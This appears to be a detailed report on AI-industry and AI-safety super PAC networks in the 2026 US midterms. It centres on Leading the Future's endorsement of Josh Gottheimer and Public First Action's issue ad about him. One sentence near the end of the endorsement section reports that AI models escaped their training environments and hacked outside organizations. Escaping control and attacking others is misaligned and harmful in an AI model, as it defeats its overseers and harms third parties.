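# Leading the Future's endorsement of Josh Gottheimer and AI super PAC money in the 2026 US midterms

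## The two AI super PAC networks and the dispute over state AI laws

In April 2026 Leading the Future, a political committee funded by investors and executives in artificial intelligence (AI), endorsed Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI. In February its main rival, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had run ads in his district presenting him as someone who could protect voters from AI harms. Each group belongs to a network of committees that spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections. By the end of June the two networks had put at least $44 million into the races of 40 House and Senate candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). The networks disagree most sharply over whether Congress should set one national rule for AI that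 overrides the laws states have passed.

### What the law allows

Leading the Future is a super PAC. Under the Federal Election Commission (FEC) guidance *Registering as a Super PAC*, such a committee may accept contributions of any size from individuals, companies, labor unions and other political committees, but it may not give money or services to a federal candidate or coordinate its advertising with one. Super PACs date from two 2010 court rulings, which the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) recounts. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court lifted a ban on corporate and union spending that urges people to vote for or against a candidate. A federal appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government cannot cap contributions to committees that do only that kind of spending.

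Such spending is called an independent expenditure. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines it as spending on a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, made without coordination with any candidate, campaign or party. The law does not limit the amount. However, contact with the campaign can make the spending count as a contribution to the candidate, which is subject to the ordinary limits and is illegal if a corporation or union paid for it.

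Public First Action, by contrast, is a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group may lobby without limit and may also campaign for candidates, provided that campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). The public generally does not learn who its large donors are.

Election law requires a nonprofit that spends at least $250 in a year on independent expenditures to tell the FEC who gave it $200 or more to further them. But the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) lists several ways a group can take part in an election without making such expenditures, such as giving money to a super PAC or running ads that don't ask for a vote.

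An ad that stops short in this way is an issue ad, which praises or criticizes a politician over some policy and often asks viewers to call the politician's office. Sponsors may still have to report issue ads that run close to an election. The rule described in the FEC's *Making electioneering communications* covers broadcast, cable and satellite ads that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election and can reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state. A sponsor that spends more than $10,000 a year on these ads must file a report. The rule does not cover ads that run earlier in the year or appear only online.

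An endorsement is a public statement of support and involves no transfer of money. A super PAC may not contribute to a candidate it endorses. It can spend money in support of the candidate only through independent expenditures, which the endorsement does not oblige it to make.

### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its launch statement, which Georgia CEO published as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named supporters including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and his wife Anna; Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir; and the AI search company Perplexity. A Republican strategist, Zac Moffatt, and a Democratic one, Josh Vlasto, run the super PAC. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and was digital director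 of a Mitt Romney campaign. Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo when he was governor of New York. Fortune (2025) noted at the launch that Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

The network campaigns mostly through two affiliated super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Political ads must name whoever paid for them, so the split keeps Democratic primary voters from seeing ads from a sponsor that also helps elect Republicans. The fourth member is a nonprofit, Build American AI, which pays for issue ads and does not have to disclose its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), and seemed ready to target politicians who wanted to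 regulate AI at the state level.

Two former members of the House, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, announced the other network, Public First, in late 2025. They meant it to counter the industry's $100 million, according to a news report that the Institute for Family Studies reproduced. A nonprofit, Public First Action, is at the center of this network. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes three committees with ties to the nonprofit: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Like Leading the Future's network, this one has super PACs, which must report their contributors, and a nonprofit, which does not have to. Public First Action does not publish its donors, but the best known of them, the AI company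 Anthropic, announced a $20 million gift in February 2026.

The two super PAC networks are distinct from OpenAI and Anthropic, though press coverage often describes their contest as one between the two companies. The companies are rivals, and Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR, that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition" between them. OpenAI is linked to Leading the Future through Brockman, who gives as an individual, and through Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The launch statement does not list OpenAI among the backers. Anthropic gave to Public First Action as a company. A spokesman told CNBC that the group may use that money only to educate the public about AI policy, though a restricted gift can free other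 funds for campaigning. Carson said that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated to his group, which suggests that donors do not divide strictly by company.

### Preemption and the fight of 2025

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state AI laws to very different degrees. It could set minimum requirements and let states go further, or set a single standard that replaces state rules. It could also impose a moratorium, which would bar states from enforcing their AI laws, usually for a fixed period, without putting a federal rule in their place.

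Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The House included a ten-year moratorium in that year's budget bill, which the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute, describes as a standalone rule for the whole country. The Senate version instead required states to hold off enforcing their AI laws to qualify for certain federal funds. In its summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the Senate Commerce Committee argued that no single state should set AI rules for everyone and warned of an "unworkable patchwork of disparate and conflicting state AI laws." The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again toward the end of the year, through the annual defense bill, and failed.

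In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty discordant state ones, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. A president cannot enact such a standard alone, so the order told White House officials to draft recommendations for Congress, as the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains. The White House published them in March 2026, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," with some exceptions. The law firm Steptoe contrasts this with a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, whose preemption is much narrower. On child safety, for example, her bill would override a state law only where it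 directly conflicts with the federal standard, and states could still protect minors more strictly.

Supporters of preemption cite cost and competition with China. They argue that a company that must satisfy fifty legislatures will build more slowly than a rival that answers to one government. In a January 2026 letter, a coalition of mostly free-market groups, including Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform, urged Congress to adopt a "comprehensive, durable national approach." Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, also signed the letter, which Independent Women (2026) published.

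Opponents reply that the states are the only governments that have acted. A commentary in Fortune (2026) reported that August that more than 250 state lawmakers had objected to federal efforts to override their AI laws. It also disputed that state laws form a patchwork. Illinois had just passed an AI accountability law that built on those of California and New York, and the commentary predicted that the states would converge on a de facto national standard. This argument is fair for laws on the developers of the most powerful models, where the large states have copied one another. It is weaker for the many other things states regulate as AI, because three similar laws on developers don't show that states are converging in those areas.

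By the summer of 2026, the parties in Congress had moved somewhat away from the previous year's all-or-nothing choice but had not agreed on a bill. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the same AI commission as Gottheimer, said there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing." He added that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a minimum federal standard.

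### What each network says it wants

In its launch statement, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep AI's benefits from reaching people, along with the supporters of such policies. Its later statements put more emphasis on rules. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto said they would judge candidates on their commitment to "advancing a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. Vlasto has denied that the group opposes state laws as such, citing New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. The group supported the law in its final, weaker form while spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of the stricter original.

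According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), Public First Action presents itself as the champion of safeguards and "strong federal regulation." The group sent candidates a questionnaire about transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security, whistleblowers, and how federal and state governments should share AI governance. When Anthropic announced its gift, it described the group as opposing federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards."

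The word "adequate" leaves room for a deal. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, then "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." His group's first ad also suggests that it does not reject preemption on principle. The ad, in Tennessee, supported Blackburn's children's safety bill and her TRUMP America AI Act, which would write the president's call for a national framework into law.

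Both networks accept some federal regulation, including a national law that displaces some state law, and both want protections for children online. They disagree about timing and about how strict the federal rules should be. Leading the Future sees uniform rules as the urgent need and wants them to be light. Public First would keep state laws in force until strong federal rules are in place. Neither has said publicly how much federal protection would be enough. A member of Congress who favors a national standard with real safeguards, but is vague about what happens to state law, can sound acceptable to both.

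### Fairshake's example

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, which spent on the 2024 elections to win friendlier laws for cryptocurrency. CNBC puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million, while NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* says that the crypto industry spent over $130 million through super PACs in the general elections, not counting the primaries.

Fairshake used the money to support candidates of both parties who were open to the crypto industry and to punish a few opponents. The candidates it supported included the Democrats Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who won their Senate races and later voted for major crypto legislation. The most prominent opponent was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost to the pro-crypto Republican Bernie Moreno. The following year, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are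 digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

It is hard to tell how much of this the money caused. Brown was defending a seat in a state that Trump carried comfortably, and he might have lost anyway. But the strategy works as long as other politicians believe he lost because he opposed the industry. White made this point about the AI committees in the WYSU report, saying that one junior member of Congress matters little to future regulation and that the larger purpose is "sending a message to other candidates." Leading the Future followed the pattern closely. It announced its fund early, endorsed candidates in both parties and chose a highly visible first target in Bores.

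The threat could be weaker for AI than for crypto, because the public is wary of AI and candidates who anger the industry can hope for help from a rival network with its own money. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that a "Death Star" would destroy them if they even raised AI policy. He also said he would rather have $50 million and 85 percent of public sentiment than $100 million and the other 15 percent. Polling gives him some support. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 percent of Americans favored AI safety even if it meant slower development, although such a preference can be widespread and still decide few votes.

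## Public First Action's February 2026 ad about Gottheimer

Public First Action began airing a 30-second ad about Gottheimer in northern New Jersey on February 23, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic announced its gift to the group. The ad said of him, "He can make sure A.I. serves us, not the other way around." The group urged viewers to ask Gottheimer to oppose legislation that would bar states from writing rules against AI scams, according to the business news site Quartz.

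That request touched only a small part of the dispute over preemption. A law overriding state AI rules could also remove the safety duties that New York and California place on AI developers, which the industry cares about far more. Public First focused on scams, which nobody defends, so it was easy for both voters and Gottheimer to agree. He had said in 2025 that he wanted "appropriate carveouts" for state AI policy, without ruling out action by Congress. He could therefore oppose the kind of bill the ad warned about and still vote for a national standard that preserved state scam laws.

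### What kind of ad it was

Public First Action ran the ad, and it is not public whether any of Anthropic's money paid for it. Quartz was too loose in attributing the ad to Anthropic. It called the ad an endorsement and described the company as "putting its seal of approval" on a moderate Democrat with pro-business ties.

Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, described it differently, telling ABC News that the group had run ads thanking Gottheimer and two other members of Congress for their AI records (Kofsky 2026, *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*). "Thanking" fits the friendly tone but leaves out the request to viewers. It also doesn't quite fit the quoted line, since "he can make sure" refers to what Gottheimer might do rather than anything he had done.

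The ad was an issue ad because it asked people to call Gottheimer's office about a bill rather than to vote for him. "Endorsement" is a fair word for the ad's tone, but it wrongly suggests that Public First was campaigning for his reelection.

Because of this difference, Public First did not have to report the ad to the FEC as an independent expenditure. The rule on electioneering communications did not apply in February either, because the 30-day period before New Jersey's June 2 primary began in early May, about ten weeks after the ad first aired. FEC data therefore do not show what the ad cost.

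Two trackers of AI money in politics are consistent with this reading. Citation Needed, run by Molly White, showed after the June primary that no committee focused on AI or cryptocurrency had made expenditures in Gottheimer's race. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI, showed before the primary that AI super PACs had spent $661,899 in New Jersey, all of it in the neighboring 8th district to support Representative Robert Menendez. If one of Public First's super PACs had paid for an ad urging a vote for Gottheimer, the spending should have appeared in both trackers. They are weaker evidence on whether other ads ran. Citation Needed lists no known ads in the race, although Public First's had aired in February. The list is compiled mostly by hand and may have gaps, according to the site.

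Gottheimer also needed little help. Citation Needed put his fundraising at $3.47 million, against $40,400 for his Republican opponent, Sean Kirrane. A group trying to affect who won House seats could have spent its money better elsewhere.

An issue ad also suits a nonprofit like Public First Action. Asking the public to press a member of Congress about a bill is lobbying, so it does not count toward the group's limit on campaigning. Such an ad is also easier to reconcile with the public-education condition on Anthropic's gift.

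### The group's other early ads

Public First's first ads had appeared on February 12, the day Anthropic announced its gift, and featured two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Quartz grouped the ads together as the organization's, but different parts of the network paid for them.

The nonprofit itself paid for both the Blackburn and Gottheimer ads. Axios described the Blackburn ad as support for two of her bills. The Spokesman-Review, in a Bloomberg story, described the same ad campaign as support for Blackburn, who was running for governor. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an ad that praises a candidate's bills during an election is likely to help the candidate. FEC records can't show which purpose came first, since the commission oversees federal elections and Blackburn was seeking a state office.

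Blackburn opposed the effort in Congress to stop states from passing AI laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026). She had already done what Public First wanted on preemption, so "thanking" her for her record was a natural description. Gottheimer's position was less settled, which makes the request to viewers in his ad easier to understand.

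The Ricketts ads were ordinary campaign ads. Defending Our Values PAC, the network's super PAC for Republicans, paid for them and reported the spending to the FEC. Transformer lists $262,625 in spending by the committee to support Ricketts, all of it in the primary. The network also supported him over a different issue, his desire to keep advanced AI chips from foreign adversaries, which is a national security policy that has little to do with state AI laws.

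Rivera-Rodriguez said the group had thanked one other member, Representative Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat. The ad about her drew much less attention than the one about Gottheimer. By the start of April, the nonprofit had run friendly ads about these two House Democrats and a Republican senator.

These ads differed from most of what the two networks' super PACs released later in the year. Koltai (2026), writing for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, praised a Utah candidate, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA." Its Republican affiliate, American Mission, called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also ran ads in Texas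 for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred that took opposite positions on Trump and did not mention AI.

The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that AI-linked groups active in Texas congressional races used generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, that obscured their ties to the industry.

A super PAC trying to win a primary has good reason to talk about the issues that move primary voters, and AI policy is seldom one of them. Public First Action's ad about Gottheimer was meant to get viewers to ask him to oppose a bill, so it had to explain what the bill would do.

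### Praise as pressure

The ad told Gottheimer's constituents that he could protect them from AI by voting against the bill. If he opposed it, he could take credit for a vote they had already heard praised, but if he supported it, he would disappoint an expectation that Public First had paid to create. The ad did not explicitly threaten to spend against him, but it showed that the group was willing to spend money in his district, and a member of Congress would recognize the implied threat.

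The ad's reported text doesn't criticize Gottheimer, so these details don't make it an attack ad. Public First also had no evident reason to alienate him, since he is a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission and the group might need his vote.

Public First used the approach again on a larger scale that July. It announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, starting with more than $7 million in advertising, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The ads featured Representative Byron Donalds of Florida and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida. Hawley had won a six-year term in 2024 and was not on the ballot that November, so the ads about him were probably meant to reward him for his position and to let other Republicans see the reward.

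Donalds resembles Gottheimer in a different way, because both groups favored him too. Axios reported in February that Leading the Future was putting $5 million behind his run for governor, so by July Public First was praising a politician its rival already supported. Public First had praised Gottheimer before Leading the Future endorsed him.

The February ad probably didn't change anything Gottheimer did. Quartz reported no response from him. The closest he came to one was a statement on March 20, when the White House released its AI recommendations to Congress. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he objected that the plan "broadly blocks state AI laws" and lacked key consumer protections. He called it a "half-measure," though he welcomed its provisions on child safety and energy costs.

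Gottheimer's statement on state laws was about as favorable as Public First could have hoped for. But it did not mention the ad, and it was consistent with the carveouts he had favored the year before. Like Carson, he also left room for preemption under the right conditions. The two men may have already agreed before the ad ran.

### Leading the Future's reply

Leading the Future responded to the ad on social media, calling Public First "Sam Bankman-Fried 2.0" and saying it had "the same people," "the same funding" and "the same self-serving agenda." Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud connected with its collapse.

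Before that he was a major political donor. In the 2022 elections he was the main funder of Protect Our Future, a super PAC that supported Democrats. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, founded a Republican counterpart, American Dream Federal Action. Both super PACs presented themselves as advocates of pandemic preparedness. Public First similarly has separate committees for the two parties, relies on technology money and campaigns in the name of preventing a disaster. Leading the Future shares the first two features, so only the cause sets Public First apart.

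The charge about funding can't be literally true of Bankman-Fried's own money, because FTX failed in 2022, three years before Carson and Stewart announced Public First. There is an older link through Anthropic, since FTX was an early investor, but FTX's bankruptcy estate sold that stake in 2024. Bankman-Fried was also the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on the dangers of AI. Some people who shared his views on AI in 2022 may well be giving to AI safety groups now. Outsiders cannot check whether any of Public First Action's undisclosed donors belonged to his circle, which leaves the group open to this kind of accusation. However, the quoted post named no donor or staff member who would support it.

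Leading the Future's side made a more specific accusation against Alex Bores, the New York candidate it was trying to defeat. In a mailer, Think Big said he had taken more than $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network, a figure that state election filings confirm, according to TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*. Those past donations to Bores do not show who was paying for Public First's ads in New Jersey.

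The comparison was also awkward for Leading the Future to make, given its own ties to the crypto industry's Fairshake. Grigera Naón (2026) made a similar objection in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* when the attacks on Bores appeared in March.

Quartz quoted no response from Public First and no criticism of Gottheimer from Leading the Future. The post criticized the group that had praised Gottheimer, but not Gottheimer himself. Leading the Future endorsed him in April.

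## Leading the Future's April 2026 endorsement of Gottheimer and four other Democrats

Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer and four other sitting House Democrats in early April 2026, about six weeks after Public First Action began running its ad in Gottheimer's district. On April 9, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) listed him among the network's recent choices, alongside Sam Liccardo of California and Yvette Clarke of New York. The other two were Jimmy Gomez of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

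A reporter called one of Liccardo's staff in early April to say the endorsement was coming, and nobody on his team had known about it, according to The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out*. So at least one of the five had not sought the group's support. It is unclear whether Gottheimer had any warning.

The group's public reasons for the endorsements are general. In mid-April, Moffatt and Vlasto described the test as commitment to a national framework for AI, which dozens of members of Congress would meet. In May the group endorsed three more House Democrats, Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Vlasto spoke of building a "broad coalition" of policymakers who believe in "putting the politics and extremes aside." The group declined to explain why it had picked Hoyle,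 according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked*. Her spokesman said she had filled out a questionnaire from Build American AI beforehand. If the April endorsements followed the same procedure, they may have rested partly on answers that voters have not seen.

### Clarke and the question of regulation

Shaw described Gottheimer and Liccardo as "business-friendly moderates." Clarke is harder to classify because she had proposed legislation to regulate high-impact AI systems in areas such as housing, employment and credit. A group opposed to all AI regulation would have had little reason to help her.

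Clarke's proposals would be federal law, however, and Leading the Future objects mainly to states writing their own rules. A federal law on AI in lending or hiring could be part of the single national standard the group says it wants. It would also apply mainly to the lenders, landlords and employers that use AI, whereas Bores's bill in New York put duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. That difference may matter to donors who have invested in those companies. But the group had not endorsed Clarke's legislation, or any other specific bill, when Transformer wrote about Hoyle in May.

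Gottheimer's endorsement is similarly puzzling. Less than three weeks before it became public, he had criticized the White House framework for broadly blocking state AI laws. Common Dreams reported that Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, urged Congress to adopt that framework. All three Democrats the network endorsed in May had also said that AI needs regulating, citing reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment.

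The endorsements show that Leading the Future is willing to support Democrats who want regulation and who disagree with its nonprofit about how far Congress should go in overriding the states. They are weaker evidence of what regulation the group itself would accept. It could support Clarke and still lobby against her bill if the bill came close to passing.

### The letter of April 15

On April 15, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, and 13 other organizations sent a letter asking the five members to disavow the endorsement. The signers included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth US, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, and several children's online safety groups. New campaign finance filings became public the same day.

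The signers objected mainly to the donors, whom they called Donald Trump's "biggest backers." They wrote that Leading the Future had taken more than $50 million from "Trump's allies atop OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz." The amount is correct but a little out of date. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had together given $50 million by mid-February, and that Greg and Anna Brockman had given another $25 million.

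The mention of Palantir is misleading. Those four people gave $75 million of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future itself raised over the election cycle, so people connected with Palantir gave it very little, if anything.

The donors have ties to Trump, and Greg Brockman has given millions to support him, but that does not mean the super PAC works for Trump. Its launch in 2025 irritated White House officials, and Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was backing a separate group, Innovation Council Action. That group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda. Ron Conway, an investor and Think Big's largest donor apart from Leading the Future, also gave to the campaign of Jack Schlossberg, a Democrat running in Manhattan.

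The signers were right about the direction of the network's policy on preemption, since Build American AI had opposed state-level rules and supported the White House plan. But they overstated how much their evidence proved. They warned that preemption would strip away safeguards for children, creators and consumers, and cited a list from the advocacy group Public Citizen of state laws that the failed 2025 moratorium would have affected. The White House plan of March 2026 was a different proposal, so that list can't show which laws the newer plan would preempt.

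The signers also wrote that large majorities of Americans in both parties worry about AI's effects on young people, jobs and privacy, and want stronger guardrails. They linked to four polling pages, one from Quinnipiac University and three from groups that campaign for AI rules. Their general point is still well supported, as an NBC News poll cited by Common Dreams found that 56 percent of respondents had a negative view of AI.

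But concern about AI doesn't imply a view on who should regulate it. Someone who wants guardrails could still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones, as Leading the Future says it does. In a separate press release that day, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) claimed that voters favor, by two to one, letting states pass their own AI laws, but it cited no poll for that figure.

### How the five members responded

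Liccardo's office gave the fullest known answer, saying he supported a federal framework that would protect children and increase transparency while avoiding "a confusing patchwork of 50 different state rules," in the words of Hoodline (2026). The answer was close to Leading the Future's argument and did not disavow the group. Ro Khanna, a fellow Silicon Valley Democrat whom the group had not endorsed, defended Liccardo to San José Spotlight as "principled, independent, thoughtful" and a leader on AI safety. Khanna said the broader problem was money in politics and mentioned his own bill to ban super PACs. By June, The Information was describing Liccardo as trying to get large AI donations out of politics.

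Gottheimer and Clarke do not appear to have replied publicly, and Gomez and Subramanyam do not appear to have disavowed the group. Hoyle distanced herself from her endorsement in mid-May but soon retreated. Transformer wrote that she would have been the first candidate to distance herself publicly. A month after the letter, none of the five had done what its signers asked, as far as Transformer knew.

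It is also unclear what "refuse this support" would have meant in practice. The coalition acknowledged that neither Liccardo nor his joint fundraising committee, the Liccardo Victory Fund, had accepted money from Leading the Future. Voters can learn almost nothing from this, since the law bars such gifts. A member can announce that the help is unwelcome, but the super PAC can still buy ads.

### What the endorsement was worth

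Leading the Future's network reported no spending to support Gottheimer. Transformer's *Think Big*, a page based on FEC filings, put the Think Big committee's independent expenditures at $18.79 million as of December 1, 2026. The amounts it lists for 17 candidates add up to that total, so the list leaves out no payments. Clarke, who won her primary, is the only one of the five Democrats endorsed in April on the list, with $289,695 in support.

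The network's other committees did not make up the difference. Citation Needed counts $10.6 million in support for Democrats across the whole network, which matches what Think Big alone spent. Build American AI could have paid for an issue ad about Gottheimer without it appearing in these figures, as Public First Action did in February, but there is no sign that it did.

Think Big spent more on the Democrats endorsed in May: $1.12 million for Torres, $638,280 for Menendez and $292,419 for Hoyle. The Menendez spending was the first large sum of AI money in a New Jersey House race, according to the New Jersey Globe report *All of a sudden, the AI industry is spending big on Rob* (Fox, 2026). That spending came in late May, more than a month after Gottheimer's endorsement.

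Gottheimer hardly needed the help. He had $12.8 million in cash in July (Wildstein, 2026), and an outlay the size of Clarke's would have added about 2 percent to that. In August, Akashic's *NJ-05*, an online forecast, gave the Democrats a 96 percent chance of holding the seat. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance at 89 percent.

Gottheimer did receive substantial help from the crypto industry. After the June primary, the crypto super PAC Protect Progress spent $512,385 to support him in the general election, according to Citation Needed. Protect Progress is the Democratic affiliate of Fairshake, for which Vlasto had been a spokesman. The two groups together spent about $236,500 supporting Gottheimer in 2024, according to ProPublica's *New Jersey’s 5th District House Race*. Andreessen Horowitz, the crypto exchange Coinbase, the venture firm 8VC and 12 other companies, or their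 executives, also gave $105,100 directly to his 2026 campaign.

Some of Leading the Future's backers therefore had financial ties to Gottheimer that do not appear in its own reports. Those ties are at least partly about crypto, and the 2024 support predates Leading the Future, so they can't be treated as payment for his views on AI. They suggest that people in the network already knew of him when it chose which Democrats to endorse.

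### Why endorse a secure incumbent?

Supporting safe candidates was normal for the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct expenditures had gone to contested general election races. Think Big spent nearly $300,000 on Hoyle, who won her primary with 78 percent of the vote, and hundreds of thousands on Jimmy Panetta of California, who faced no serious competition. So the safety of Gottheimer's seat cannot by itself explain why the network spent nothing on him, and his bank balance may be a better explanation.

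Groups often support likely winners to build a record of victories that impresses other politicians. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC, and two more had yet to face voters. Gottheimer was probably not among the 28, because CNBC seems to have counted only candidates on whom the network had spent money, and it had spent nothing on him. Those 28 candidates and the 11 races CNBC counted for the other network together come close to the 40 candidates who had attracted money from either. The money for Hoyle and Panetta fits the motive of building a winning record much better than the Gottheimer endorsement does.

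The endorsement also does not look like a reward for past loyalty. Gottheimer had just criticized the federal plan that the network's nonprofit supported, and Clarke had proposed new rules for AI. Of the three, only Liccardo, who shared the group's worry about a patchwork of state laws, would be an obvious choice for a reward. A better explanation may be the Fairshake model, which Sledge describes as giving money to "allies or potential allies from both parties." Gottheimer is a plausible potential ally because he wanted federal action and had not ruled out overriding some state laws.

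Leading the Future may also have wanted to keep Public First from claiming Gottheimer as its candidate after the February ad, and an endorsement was an easy way to do that. However, this would explain only one of the five endorsements, because Public First's early ads had not featured Clarke, Liccardo, Gomez or Subramanyam.

A desire to look bipartisan explains the group of five better. In early April the network's most visible work in Democratic politics was its campaign against Bores, on which the industry had already spent more than $2.4 million. Endorsing five sitting Democrats, including the chair of the Congressional Black Caucus, cost nothing and helped answer the charge that the network was undermining the party. Its spending was less balanced, and none of it went to opposing a Republican. Citation Needed's totals show $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting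 Democrats, and $8.2 million opposing Bores.

The best explanation for these endorsements is access to people who could shape a federal AI law. In December 2025, Gottheimer became a founding co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, whose tasks included helping "craft the Democratic policy and legislative agenda on AI" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *RELEASE*, 2025). Clarke was a senior member of the Energy and Commerce Committee (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2025), which has some jurisdiction over AI policy. Liccardo led the innovation and technology working group of the New Democrats, a caucus of centrist House Democrats (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2025). Menendez, whom Leading the Future endorsed in May, also sat on Energy and Commerce.

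The phone call to Liccardo's office counts somewhat against this explanation. A group trying to start a relationship with a congressman would normally tell him about its endorsement before a reporter did. An endorsement without money also gives a member little reason to return the favor, especially a member with $12.8 million in the bank. Its value for gaining access depends on the possibility that the group will later spend money to support the member or an opponent.

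If the group hoped to make Gottheimer more cautious about regulation, it did not visibly succeed. In August, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their training environments and hacked outside organizations, he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). Leading the Future could still have found that position acceptable, depending on whether the rules were federal and how they affected state law.

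## The money reported in April 2026 and afterwards

New campaign finance reports covering January through March became public on April 15, the day the coalition sent its letter to Gottheimer and the other four Democrats. Leading the Future (2026) reported taking in $25.2 million and paying out $13.4 million in those months. It had begun the year with $39.3 million, so it had $51.1 million at the end of March.

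### Leading the Future's donors and transfers

Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million in contributions, according to Axios. The remaining $225,000 was probably bank interest, which had brought in a similar amount in 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were among the largest donors in the country that year. By May they had put more than $115 million into the 2026 elections, according to a New York Times figure discussed in The Intercept's *AIPAC, AI, Crypto and Gambling Are Hiding Their Big Election Spends*. The $50 million they had given Leading the Future was less than half of that.

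Leading the Future gave $13 million to affiliates. Think Big and American Mission each received $5 million, and $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee that the Tech Oversight Project expected to spend on the governor's race. All other costs came to about $350,000. Leading the Future doesn't buy the network's campaign ads itself, and Transformer reported that it had made no independent expenditures as of early June.

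The filing for 2025 lists just as few donors. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in August, $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman in September and $100,000 from Perplexity. The launch statement had named Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity alongside the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz, but Lonsdale and Perplexity contributed far less. Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission, and Ron Conway, the other prominent backer, gave $500,000 to Think Big.

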